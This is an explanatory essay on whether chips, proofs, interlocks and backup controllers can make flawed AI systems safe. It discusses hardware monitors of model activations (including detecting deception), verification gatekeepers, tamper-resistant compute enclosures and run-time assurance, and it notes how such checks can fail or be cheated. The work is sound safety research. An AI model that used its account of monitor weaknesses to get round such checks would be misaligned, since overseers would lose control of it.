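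Hooker argues that specialised chips now put other ideas at a similar disadvantage. Capsule networks, a type of image model meant to handle rotated objects better, run reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs. By Hooker's 2020 figures, developing a chip for an unusual idea costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) extends the concern to transformers, the type of network behind most large language models. As companies design chips for transformers, alternatives become harder to try.

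Hooker makes no claim about safety. Her essay would support an argument for safer hardware only if someone found a type of model that is easier to check and that loses to other models mainly because current chips run it badly.

In an ordinary language model, nearly every weight is nonzero, so each internal number affects many others, and it is hard to trace how the model reached an answer. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

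They then gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as closing quoted text with the matching quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could still do it with everything else frozen at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. The one for quotation marks had 12 nodes and nine connections, few enough for a person to follow.

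Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. The researchers found that it averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far, roughly like this:

signal = number of open brackets / number of tokens

Two open brackets in 10 tokens would give 0.2, but in 100 tokens only 0.02. The researchers therefore expected the sparse model to close too few brackets at the end of a long list, and it did. Reading the circuit revealed a systematic failure and the condition that triggers it, which is what a safety engineer would want from a checkable model. But the sparse model made the same mistake as ordinary models of similar ability, so a checkable model isn't necessarily correct.

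The drawback is that sparse models need an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, according to Gao and colleagues. This is partly because of how GPUs are designed. The units on an H100 that multiply solid blocks of numbers can do about 989 trillion operations a second, while the rest of the chip can do about 60 trillion. A sparse model's weights are scattered and don't form solid blocks, so it can't make good use of the faster units.

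The researchers argue that a purpose-built chip couldn't close the gap either, which suggests that sparse models haven't simply lost a hardware lottery. A chip for sparse models has to send each weight individually to the right arithmetic circuit, and the wiring takes up space that an ordinary AI chip can fill with more arithmetic circuits. The researchers reasoned from chip layouts without building a chip, so a clever design might do better than they expect. They think sparse models of this kind are unlikely ever to match the leading models.

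Logic-gate networks are a better example of hardware favouring a checkable model. They replace multiplication with simple operations on bits, such as AND and OR, which a chip's logic gates perform directly. In *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025) translated such networks into logical formulas that a solver can check for robustness and fairness, making formal proof feasible for small networks. The networks still predicted well on the five benchmark datasets tested.

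The same networks are extremely fast on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the owner can reconfigure. *LILogic Net* (2025) lists one with 566,000 gates that recognises handwritten digits with 99.23% accuracy, at 200 million images a second. But recognising a digit in a tiny image is very easy by current standards, and some of the networks in the comparison were already too large for the FPGA. For now, the evidence supports using special chips for small, checkable components, and gives little reason to expect a checkable chatbot.

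### Limiting what an output can reach

Hardware can also prevent harm by restricting the actions that follow from an output. Let *U* be the set of actions the hardware allows, and let *A*(*x*) now stand for the acceptable actions. The system is safe whatever the model computes if:

*U* ⊆ *A*(*x*) for every *x*

In words, every action the hardware allows must be acceptable in every situation. This condition doesn't involve *f*, so nobody has to understand the model to check it. For payments, an assistant meets the condition if it has no access to the bank account. CHERI can enforce such limits on a program's use of memory, and physical interlocks enforce them on machines.

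The condition is hard to meet while keeping the system useful. A £5,000 payment limit stops the invoice assistant from paying £12,000 on a £1,200 bill, but not from paying £4,000 on a £400 bill. A car has to drive on in some situations and stop in others, so hardware that allowed only stopping would make it safe but useless. If the hardware allows both, a misread stop sign can still cause a crash.

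Designers therefore have to accept either some remaining risk or a smaller range of uses. Dobbe draws a similar lesson from the Tesla crash, suggesting that the maker should either make predictable hazards such as crossing lorries detectable or use the vision system only where its errors can't create a hazard. Waymo's cars can't enter a freeway construction zone while they are banned from the freeway, even if their software is as flawed as before. A regulator imposed that restriction rather than a chip, but it works the same way and has the same drawback, since passengers lose the freeway service.

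This approach has by far the best record of the ways hardware might help with a flawed model, because it relies on methods that engineers have used for decades. But it protects only against actions that someone thought to block, and it works least well for general-purpose assistants, which are useful because they can do many different things.

### Monitoring a model's internal activity

A chip could copy a model's internal numbers to a separate monitor as the model runs. If certain patterns reliably came before harmful answers, the monitor could stop the model before it finished. A clear advantage over doing this in software would be that an attacker who took control of the server couldn't switch off the monitor or edit its records.

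But software can already read the numbers on an ordinary GPU, so access to them isn't the main difficulty. Gao and colleagues also changed them, without special hardware. They trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with a layer-by-layer translation between the two, and found the number in the sparse model that represents the type of quotation mark. When they altered the corresponding numbers in the ordinary model, it became much more likely to close a double-quoted text with a single quotation mark.

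The hard part is working out what the numbers mean. The researchers spent about a day on each of the three circuits they explained in detail, all for very simple tasks in very small models. Even in these models, some concepts were spread over several nodes that also had other functions. A monitoring chip attached to a leading model would record millions of numbers for every token, and its designers wouldn't know which numbers to watch.

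Gao and colleagues suggest training a sparse counterpart that explains a leading model only on a few important kinds of behaviour, such as deception. That could give a monitoring chip something specific to detect. So far they have tried the translation on two tasks, one about quotation marks and the other about whether a line of code should end in a colon.

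## Could a chip refuse to run AI that lacks a safety proof?

A chip could refuse to run any program that lacks a safety proof, and the proof checker would be fairly simple. But the chip would reject nearly every AI system in use today, because nobody can yet state what a chatbot must never do in a form that a machine can check. Proving that a model with billions of weights complies would be a further problem. The idea began with small pieces of ordinary software, and it works far better for them.

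### A machine that runs nothing by default

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made this proposal to a US Senate subcommittee in 2023, at the end of *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*. He was worried about people who deploy dangerous AI on purpose. He thinks policing the spread of software is essentially impossible because software is so easy to copy. But only a few producers make advanced chips, in factories that cost tens of billions of dollars, so governments could require those producers to build in a check.

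Today's computers run any software they haven't identified as malicious. Russell wants them to run only software that has been shown to be safe. At first the chip would only look for a digital signature from an authorised software producer. Later the software would carry its own proof of safety, which would remove the need for a licensing authority. His slides for a talk, *Safe AI*, add the requirement that approved software run only on hardware that makes this check, so anyone who kept an old machine without the check would lose access to new software.

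In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) call a chip that won't run AI without a safety proof "provably compliant hardware", and they want the same kind of check in drones, DNA synthesisers and chip factories. They imagine a terrorist group that wants to release a virus. The design software would not design it, the GPUs would not run uncertified software, the synthesiser would not make the DNA, and the drones would not fly.

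### Proof-carrying code

George Necula and Peter Lee of Carnegie Mellon University worked out the basic mechanism in the 1990s for a more modest purpose, running outside code safely in the kernel, the core of an operating system. Such code is risky because the kernel has access to all of a computer's memory. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, the kernel publishes a safety policy, and the code's supplier attaches a formal proof that the code obeys it.

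Suppose the policy is that a program may write only inside its buffer, a block of memory with 100 places numbered 0 to 99. The program is supposed to fill the buffer with zeros:

1. Set *i* to 0.
2. If *i* < 100, write a zero in place *i*. Otherwise stop.
3. Add 1 to *i* and go back to step 2.

The checker reads through the program without running it and finds one instruction that writes to memory. The policy requires this to be true every time the program reaches that instruction:

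0 ≤ *i* ≤ 99

The supplier's proof first shows that *i* is a whole number and never negative, however often the loop repeats. This is true at the start, when *i* is 0, and adding 1 can't make it false. The program reaches the write only if *i* < 100, which for a whole number means at most 99. Together, these facts prove the required condition. The checker confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule of logic, then lets the program run at full speed.

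If an attacker changes the 100 in the test to 101, the test shows only that *i* is at most 100. The last step of the proof no longer follows, so the checker rejects the program. Rewriting the proof won't help the attacker, because the program does write to place 100 and no valid proof can show otherwise. Necula points out in *Proof-Carrying Code* that the host computer needs no cryptography or outside authority to do this. CHERI enforces a similar limit by blocking the bad write when it happens, whereas proof-carrying code keeps the program from starting.

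The proof shows only that the program follows the policy. A program that was supposed to fill the buffer with invoice totals could fill it with zeros and still pass.

An AI model's weights are data for the numerical code that uses them. A programmer could prove once that this code never writes outside its buffer, and the proof would hold for any weights, including those of a model trained to write malicious software. To block dangerous models, a chip would need a proof that covers both the code and the weights.

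Checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Tegmark and Omohundro note that a checker for Metamath, a language for formal proofs, takes only 300 lines of Python. When searching for a proof, the number of candidates grows exponentially with the proof's length. If each symbol can take two values, a 40-symbol proof has 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, candidates. Splitting the problem into two separate 20-symbol proofs leaves only about 2.1 million. Their plan therefore lets an AI write the code and the proof, but not the checker.

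### Four steps from algorithm to proof

Tegmark and Omohundro describe four steps for producing proof-carrying code: find the algorithm, write the specification, generate the code, and prove that the code meets the specification. For the invoice assistant, the first step means finding a method of telling a total from a tax number. Machine learning already does this better than human programmers, but it leaves the method hidden in the weights.

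They want humans to keep control of the specification step, with help from AI. Some rules for invoices are easy to write, such as never paying the same invoice number twice. "Pay the amount on the invoice" is much harder, because someone would have to define which marks on a smudged scan count as the amount.

In 2023 the authors thought the two hard steps were generating the code and proving it. They expected that the finished programs would "generally not be neural networks", because the inner workings of neural networks seemed too messy to verify easily. In their view, a neural network's advantage is in learning, because training can improve it through many small changes to its weights. Once the network has learned a method, ordinary software should be able to carry it out just as efficiently. An AI could write that software directly, or a second AI could study the network and extract the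 method from it.

In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes how he and Ziming Liu trained a network to add binary numbers. An automated tool turned what the network had learned into a Python program. They then used Dafny, a language for verified software, to prove that the program adds every pair of numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. Tegmark calls this a toy example. Addition has a one-line specification and an algorithm people already knew, while an invoice reader has neither.

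Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a software-testing tool with about a million users, doubts that this approach can compete. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he welcomes verified software wherever it works as well as a learned model. But he expects learned models to remain better at many tasks, and those models would still need to be made safe in some other way. The history of AI supports his view so far, since programmers spent decades writing rules for vision and translation before neural networks outperformed those rules.

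Tegmark and Omohundro also acknowledge a timing problem. An AI that can turn all of its own knowledge into code may need roughly human-level general ability, and by the time such an AI exists, it could be too late to make AI safe this way. They hope tools for studying networks from the outside will be ready sooner.

### Cheaper proofs and the specification problem

Until recently, formal verification was rare because proofs took so much work to write. The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of code, whose proof took roughly 20 person-years. In 2026, AI greatly reduced the work needed to produce machine-checked proofs, and by the end of the year AI systems were settling open problems in mathematics and supplying proofs that a computer could check.

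Making proofs easier doesn't help if the specification is wrong. Suppose a programmer specifies only that a sorting program's output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, and the proof is trivial. The programmer forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Similarly, an assistant that never pays anyone satisfies the rule "never pay more than the supplier is owed". The checker will accept both programs, and only someone who knows what the software is for will notice the problem.

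The gap is much larger for AI in general. Russell told the senators that researchers didn't know how to write a safety criterion that would prohibit just those systems that pose an existential risk. Until someone writes one, his chip has no suitable criterion to check a powerful model against.

The British research agency ARIA has spent two years working on how to do this in practice. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme has £59 million. It set out in 2024 to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through "gatekeepers" that verify it. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, the programme's director at the time, says he dropped plans to fund specialised AI for writing proofs because general models were improving so fast that they would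 probably acquire the skill anyway.

His successor, Nora Ammann, writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's updated plan of May 2026, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on verification tools, with cybersecurity as the first application. Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start, because "no outsider can read this message" is far easier to specify than "this model is harmless". There is also a good precedent in an American military research programme, where verified software that included seL4 withstood sustained attacks by security testers, even on a helicopter with a crew.

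Ammann expects that as AI takes over writing the proofs, trust will depend mostly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully. The programme is now mainly a way to protect software and infrastructure from capable AI, and much less a way to decide which AI may run.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

A proof about a program's memory needs to describe only the computer, but a proof that the program won't hurt anyone must also describe the world it acts on. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse, Russell, Tegmark, Omohundro and colleagues, 2024) sets out a framework for such proofs with three components. The safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable, the world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and the verifier checks that the system meets the specification according to that model.

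For example, suppose an AI controls the heater of a water tank that must never exceed 80°C. The world model gives the temperature *T* a minute from now, where *h* is the heating the AI chooses and *d* is the heat the tank loses, both in degrees:

*T*(next) = *T* + *h* − *d*, with *d* between 0 and 2

At 77°C, the AI proposes 4 degrees of heating. The result could be anywhere from 79°C to 81°C, so the verifier rejects the proposal. It would accept 3 degrees, which gives at most 80°C. This works without knowing the exact heat loss, as long as the loss stays within the range. But the verifier sometimes rejects an action that would have been safe. If the tank had lost 1.5 degrees, for example, 4 degrees of heating would have brought it to only 79.5°C.

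The guarantee is only as good as the model. If the world model has a probability of at most *ε* of being wrong at each step, Dalrymple and colleagues give this lower limit on the probability that the system stays safe for *n* steps:

probability of staying safe ≥ (1 − *ε*)ⁿ

With an *ε* of one in 10,000 and a step every minute, the limit falls to about 87% after one day. The tank may well be safer than that, but the proof no longer shows it.

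The framework doesn't require the AI to be understandable. A neural network can choose the heating, as long as the verifier checks every choice. In this version, the chip would run the network without a proof about its weights, and the system would block unsafe actions rather than unsafe models.

The difficulty rises steeply with the range of things the world model has to cover:

| Property to prove | What the world model must describe |
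|---|---|
| A program writes only inside its buffer | The processor and its memory |
| A tank stays below 80°C | The heater and the possible heat loss |
| A car never hits a pedestrian | Roads, weather, sensors and human movement |
| A chatbot never gives harmful advice | The user, and what the user does with the advice |

Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications on a scale from 0, for none, to 7, for one that covers everything people might want in every situation. Hand-written rules for a few limited properties are at level 3. For the chatbot, they consider requiring only that it never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but a verifier would then need a reliable way to extract a model's beliefs. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the framework, concedes that the framework isn't a promising way to build safe chatbots, because language is too open a domain,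 and suggests using it for electrical grids and supply chains instead.

### What verifiers can prove about neural networks

Verification tools can prove some properties of a neural network directly from its weights. The most common is robustness, which means that no small change to a particular input will change the answer.

Take a tiny network with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂. It calculates two intermediate values and subtracts one from the other to get the lead of "stop" over "speed limit":

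*h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂)

*h*₂ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂)

lead = *h*₁ − *h*₂

For the inputs 1 and 0.5, the lead is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. If an attacker can change each input by up to 0.1, the first intermediate value must lie between 1.3 and 1.7, and the second between 0.3 and 0.7. The lead is then at least 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6, so "stop" always wins. This calculation covers infinitely many inputs, which testing could not do.

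The method can underestimate the lead because it treats the two intermediate values as independent. If the attacker can change each input by up to 0.3, the method gives a lower limit of −0.2 and the proof fails, although the lead never drops below 0.4. In deeper networks, this error builds up from layer to layer. A tool can remove it by checking the cases where each unit is zero and where it is positive separately, but a network with *k* units has up to 2ᵏ combinations of these cases. For 300 units that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so practical tools have to rule out most combinations without examining them.

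In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues, working mainly at Stanford University, did this for 45 networks of 300 units each, from an experimental collision-avoidance system for aircraft. They proved, for example, that the score for one of the possible instructions stays below a set limit when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. They also found inputs that broke another expected rule, which is just as useful to an engineer. Such tools have since been used on much larger networks. By 2023, the test problems in their annual competition included an image classifier with about 138 million weights, though the tools only had to check very small changes to its images.

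Even a small language model with 8 billion weights is nearly 60 times larger than that classifier. Hatfield-Dodds considers a model with a few billion weights far too large for verification tools to handle usefully. He adds that proofs often treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact, which makes their conclusions irrelevant to the real model. The rounding objection is weaker when the margin is large, as in the example above, where rounding errors would have to add up to 0.6 to change the answer.

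Another obstacle besides size is that robustness is a much weaker property than safety. A proof about one photograph of a stop sign doesn't cover the next photograph, and a sticker on the sign may change the image by more than the proof allows. If the network misreads the original photograph, the tool may prove only that the network will misread all similar ones too. For language models, nobody appears to have proved anything as broad as "gives no help to people who mean harm".

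Controllers are more promising, because engineers can often say which states are dangerous. One method uses a Lyapunov function, a number that measures how far a system is from its target. For a tank with a target of 60°C, it could be:

*V* = (*T* − 60)²

If every action the network can choose makes *V* smaller whenever the tank is off target, the temperature can never drift further from the target. Ammann wants AI to find such functions for complicated systems like power grids, and a small trusted program to check them. Checking a function takes comparatively little computation, though finding one may be very hard.

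### The dispute over the physical world

The main disagreement about these proposals is over their use outside the computer. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes and answers an essay by Andrew Dickson, who argues that a proof applies only to a simplified model of the world. He gives the example of NASA's Perseverance rover. Engineers verified that its landing software was free of certain bugs, but nobody proved that the rover would land safely on Mars, or even that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the computer.

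Omohundro agreed with many of Dickson's points but drew a different conclusion. He replied that physicists already have complete laws for everyday conditions, and that engineers can design new systems to be easy to verify, so they don't need to verify existing ones. The second point is stronger, because seL4 shows that designing for verification can work. Complete physical laws help much less. As Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote, physics alone can't show whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on facts about human cells.

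DNA synthesis became the test case because Tegmark and Omohundro want synthesisers to require a proof of safety. Hatfield-Dodds says this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes a cautious shortcut, in which a virus is shown to be unable to infect people by checking each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells and showing that no pair lets the virus in. This would block some useful gene therapies, and by the post's own account the whole scheme is beyond current abilities. It would also miss other dangers, such as DNA that makes a harmless bacterium produce a toxin.

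Hatfield-Dodds also complains that the framework only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong. Defenders answer that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, and that with a formal model they are at least written down, so others can criticise them. They also deny promising perfection. Martinez Suñe, replying to Dickson, points out that a specification can set a limit on the probability of harm instead of requiring a failure rate of zero.

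On their book's website, in *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say that a proof of AI safety is probably impossible even in principle, although they believe that superintelligent AI built with current methods would kill everyone. Their example is the Rowhammer attack, in which a program changes a memory cell it can't access by rapidly accessing the cells on either side. According to the computer's circuit diagram, this should be impossible.

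Rowhammer defeats the proof about the buffer in this way. A program could write only to places 0 to 99, as proved, and still change memory outside the buffer by writing to the same places repeatedly. Engineers could change the policy to limit repeated writes, but only after someone had discovered the effect.

This weakens the claim in *Provably Safe Systems* that proof is the only path to controllable AI. Tegmark and Omohundro argue from a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel that if a safety property of a computer has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a sufficiently capable AI may find. But the theorem applies to the mathematical description of the computer, and Rowhammer works through physics that the description leaves out. A property can also have a proof that is far too long for anyone to find, so the lack of a known proof doesn't show that a system is unsafe.

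### Checking how a chip is used

Dickson also questions how anyone would know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests using flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, a proposal for chips that can give trustworthy reports about how they are used.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a second, smaller "guarantee processor". All data going in or out would pass through this processor, which could encrypt the data and sign statements about it with a secret key. If someone tried to open the enclosure, sensors would trigger erasure of the key and could also blow tiny fuses to disable the AI chip. The guarantee processor could also enforce rules, for instance by blocking the chip if its owner didn't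 install an update every three months.

The amount of computation used for training is one thing such a chip could report. The total is a simple product:

operations = chips × operations per second × seconds

A run on 10,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for 30 days, takes about 10²⁵ operations. The chips could add up their counts and confirm that the total is below an agreed limit without revealing the exact figure or anything else about the model. Two rival countries could therefore check each other's promises. The chips could also report roughly where they are, or refuse to run a large job without a valid licence.

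None of these facts shows that a model behaves well. A medical assistant and a model trained to break into computers could use the same number of operations in the same building. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips could require safety tests during training and stop the run if a model failed, but they say that designing tests a developer can't cheat is a very difficult open problem. FlexHEGs need no formal definition of harm, which makes them much more practical than a chip that requires a safety proof. The main difficulty is building an enclosure that can resist attack by governments, and Petrie and colleagues expect early versions to compromise on security.

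### Signatures and keys fixed in silicon

Russell's first stage and the flexHEG reports both depend on digital signatures, and therefore on cryptography. RSA, a widely used system, shows how a chip could check an approval. The approver publishes two numbers, here 33 and 3, and keeps a third, 7, secret. Suppose the software has a fingerprint of 4, calculated from its contents. To sign it, the approver raises 4 to the power of 7, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, which is 16. The chip raises 16 to the power of 3 and divides by 33:

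16³ = 4,096 = 124 × 33 + 4

The remainder matches the fingerprint, so the chip runs the software. But anyone who works out that 33 is 3 × 11 can calculate the secret 7 and sign any software. Real systems use numbers with more than 600 digits, which are far harder to factor.

Manufacturers often fix the public numbers, or a fingerprint of them, permanently in the chip, so that an intruder can't substitute their own. The program that checks the signature may be permanent too. This protects the chip only as long as nobody can break the mathematics behind the signature. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the algorithms and saw no immediate threat to the public. The Financial Times reported that the findings don't break RSA-2048, the version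 of RSA that uses numbers about 617 digits long.

Without the names, chip makers can't yet tell whether their products are affected. If a weakness allowed forgery of the signatures a chip accepts, anyone who knew the method could make the chip run any model. If the chip's checking program were permanent, its owner would have to replace the hardware, much as the owner of an HC1 has to replace it to correct the weights. A forger could also fake a flexHEG's reports. Proof-checking would still work because it uses no keys, but users would lose a way to confirm that a distant machine had done it.

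The two companies say that the newer US standards, designed to resist quantum computers, are not affected, so designers of new chips can use those. Some existing chips can also accept a new key or a new checking program. These chips check the old kind of signature to confirm that an update is genuine, so the owner has to install the update before anyone learns to forge that signature.

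## Can an interlock or backup controller make the whole system fail-safe?

An interlock or a backup controller can make a system fail-safe against a particular hazard, even if nobody fully understands the program in charge or has proved anything about it. An interlock blocks a hazardous action unless set conditions hold. For example, a microwave oven's door switch cuts the power when someone opens the door. A backup controller takes over when the main controller is about to break a safety limit. The best-known evidence for interlocks comes from a medical machine that lacked some of them.

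### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Hospitals installed only 11, and between June 1985 and January 1987 the machines gave six patients massive overdoses, causing deaths and serious injuries. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructed what happened from lawsuits and government files.

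The machine treated shallow tumours with electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. It made X-rays by firing electrons at a metal target, which required a beam about 100 times as strong as the one for electron treatment. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path: magnets to spread the electrons, the target and a filter for X-rays, or a mirror for aiming. If the strong beam came on without the target in place, the patient would receive far too much radiation.

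AECL's previous model, the Therac-20, was based on a machine that had worked without a computer, and it kept that machine's protective circuits and mechanical interlocks. For the Therac-25, AECL relied more on software for safety and decided not to duplicate all of these hardware protections.

One software error appeared only when the operator typed quickly. In Tyler, Texas, in 1986, an operator entered X-rays by mistake and changed the entry to electrons within eight seconds. The program was setting magnets at the time and registered only part of the change. It moved the turntable to the electron position but kept the strong beam.

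A different mistake caused an overdose in Yakima, Washington, in 1987. The program used a counter that went back to zero on every 256th pass because it could not hold a number above 255. When the counter was at zero, the program skipped the check of the turntable. The operator happened to press the "set" button at one of those moments.

The staff had no good way of noticing an overdose because the dose sensors couldn't accurately measure such a strong beam. Leveson and Turner report that the sensors showed a low dose instead. When the Yakima hospital reported a suspected overdose in early 1986, AECL replied that an overdose was impossible.

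AECL's confidence came partly from a 1983 safety analysis, which gave the event "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of one in 100 billion, with no justification. The analysis included random failures of the computer's hardware but excluded errors in the program, the systematic failures that later injured patients.

The Therac-20's software had related mistakes, but the machine injured nobody. At a University of Chicago clinic, students who edited their entries in unusual ways sometimes blew the machine's fuses, because its circuits kept the beam from coming on. Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, concludes that software is safe or unsafe only in the context of the machine it controls.

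### Why a simple block can work

AECL offered to correct the software. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also required a hardware interlock on the turntable, because its staff couldn't hope to find every way in which the program might fail. AECL also added a circuit that measures the radiation and stops the beam after a single pulse if the level is unsafe.

A count of the possible cases shows why the interlock was easier to trust. The Therac-25's computer had 32K of memory, which is at least 262,144 bits. The number of different states those bits can be in has about 79,000 digits, so nobody could test more than a tiny fraction of them. A simplified turntable interlock has six cases:

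| Turntable position | Weak beam | Strong beam |
|---|---|---|
| Magnets, for electrons | Allow | Block |
| Target, for X-rays | Block | Allow |
| Mirror, for aiming | Block | Block |

A technician can test all six in an afternoon. The interlock would have stopped the beam in both the Tyler and Yakima accidents, even though they had different causes, and its designer would not have needed to know about either cause.

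A hospital could replace the program with a neural network and the interlock would work the same way, because it checks only the turntable and the beam.

An interlock blocks only the hazard it was built for. If a doctor prescribes ten times the right dose of electrons and the turntable is in the electron position, this interlock won't stop the treatment. An interlock also has to be independent of the software. The Therac-25 had some interlocks that cut the power after a hardware fault, but it relied on the same faulty software for much of the checking of its setup. Leveson found the same practice 30 years later in aircraft, nuclear plants and weapons, where software often replaces or controls the hardware backups.

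### Run-time assurance

Blocking a command is enough to make a radiation machine safe, because it harms nobody with its beam off. An aircraft still needs a working controller after a command is blocked, so engineers use run-time assurance, in which a simple, thoroughly checked monitor watches a complex controller and switches control to a trusted backup before the system crosses a safety limit.

The computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed an early version, called Simplex, in the 1990s. It repeats these steps many times a second:

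1. The complex controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor works out where the system could be by the next check if the command goes through.
3. If the backup could still keep the system safe from there, the monitor lets the command through.
4. Otherwise, the backup takes over immediately.

Let *R* be the set of states from which the backup can keep the system safe. The monitor allows a command *u* in state *s* only if:

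next(*s*, *u*) ∈ *R*

Suppose the system starts inside *R*. At each step, either the monitor confirms that the next state is in *R*, or the backup is in control and keeps the system there. The system therefore never leaves *R*. This argument depends on the monitor, the backup and the prediction in step 2, but not on the complex controller, which could be a neural network or a program that picks commands at random.

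In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft. A second controller uses the simpler control laws of the older Boeing 747, which had been in use for about 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the older laws can handle. Passengers' safety then depends mainly on the older laws, while the new software gives them a smoother flight.

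The F-16 fighter has such a system, with the pilot as the complex controller. Before the US Air Force began to install it in 2014, about three quarters of F-16 pilot deaths came from flying a working aircraft into the ground. Pilots can lose track of which way is up, or they can faint in a hard turn, and an audible warning is of little use to a pilot who has fainted.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the terrain. It keeps calculating the path the aircraft would take if it rolled its wings level and pulled up at about five times the force of gravity. When that path is about to come too close to the ground, the system carries out the manoeuvre, then returns control to the pilot.

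In 2016 a student pilot passed out over Arizona, and his F-16 dived at more than 600 knots until the system pulled it up. Lockheed Martin, which makes the aircraft, credits the system with saving more than ten pilots. These cases are fairly convincing because the system waits until after an alert pilot would normally have pulled up.

The developers required the system first to do no harm, then to avoid getting in the pilot's way, and only then to prevent collisions. Fighter pilots fly low on purpose, and they would switch off a system that kept interrupting them. Because preventing collisions comes last, the system leaves some crashes unprevented, for instance when an aircraft is flying too slowly to pull up.

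The system works even though nobody has written a specification for a fighter pilot's judgement or proved anything about it. This is good evidence that run-time assurance could also protect against a learned controller, as long as the danger is as clearly defined as hitting the ground.

### When the backup must take over

Suppose a neural network drives a car at 20 metres per second, or 72 km/h. The backup can brake at 6 m/s², and the monitor checks the road every 0.1 seconds. If the monitor leaves the network in charge, the car will travel for another 0.1 seconds before the next chance to brake. With *v* for the speed, *t* for the check interval and *a* for the braking rate, the car needs this much room:

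distance = *vt* + *v*² / 2*a* = 20 × 0.1 + 20² / (2 × 6) = 2 + 33.3 = 35.3 m

The backup must act by the time a stationary obstacle is 35.3 metres away. If the obstacle is at 34 metres and the monitor waits for the next check, the car will have 32 metres left and need 33.3 to stop.

The formula also gives a speed limit. If the sensors can see only 30 metres ahead, the car must be able to stop within that distance:

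0.1*v* + *v*² / 12 = 30, so *v* ≈ 18.4 m/s

Above that speed, about 66 km/h, an obstacle could come into view too late for the car to stop. The monitor therefore has to slow the car as soon as fog reduces visibility, before any obstacle appears.

Both results depend heavily on the road surface:

| Road | Braking rate | Distance needed at 20 m/s | Top speed with 30 m of visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
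| Dry | 6 m/s² | 35.3 m | 18.4 m/s |
| Wet | 3 m/s² | 68.7 m | 13.1 m/s |
| Icy | 1 m/s² | 202 m | 7.6 m/s |

A monitor set for a dry road will brake far too late on a wet one. If it is always set for ice, the car will be safe but will slow to 27 km/h whenever visibility drops to 30 metres. Designers can reduce this conflict between safety and speed by measuring tyre grip, but the safety argument then depends on that measurement, which may be wrong.

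The monitor must also allow for the worst command the network could give before the next check. If the network could accelerate the vehicle at 3 m/s² during the tenth of a second between checks, the stopping distance on a dry road grows from 35.3 to 36.4 metres. Brakes that take another 0.2 seconds to engage would add about 4 metres.

The rule can't prevent some collisions. If a child runs into the road 15 metres ahead and the vehicle needs more than that to stop, braking can reduce the speed of the impact but can't prevent it.

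The monitor's sensors matter as much as its calculations. A laser scanner can measure the distance to something solid without identifying it, so the monitor can brake for a lorry that the neural network fails to recognise. The scanner won't help with a misread stop sign at an empty junction, because nothing solid is in the way. To catch that mistake, the monitor would need its own learned model to read the sign.

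### Five conditions

Interlocks and backup controllers work under five conditions:

1. The system has a known safe state.
2. Sensors can measure the hazard.
3. There is enough time to act after the measurement.
4. The backup works when it is needed.
5. The main controller can't alter the monitor.

The Therac-25 failed the second condition when its dose sensors gave a low reading for a huge dose. A car on an icy road may fail the third and fourth. Ordinary bugs often cause failures of the fifth. If the monitor and the main controller share a processor and memory, a bug in one program can overwrite the limits the other enforces. Car makers therefore put monitors on a separate part of the chip with its own memory, such as the isolated domain of the Texas Instruments TDA4VM.

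Four systems meet these conditions to very different degrees:

| Condition | Robot arm | Robotaxi | Chatbot | Agent changing a database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe state | Stopped with brakes on | Depends on where it stops | Usually silence | Only if the change can be undone |
| Measurable hazard | Yes | Distances, but not people's intentions | Rarely | For simple rules |
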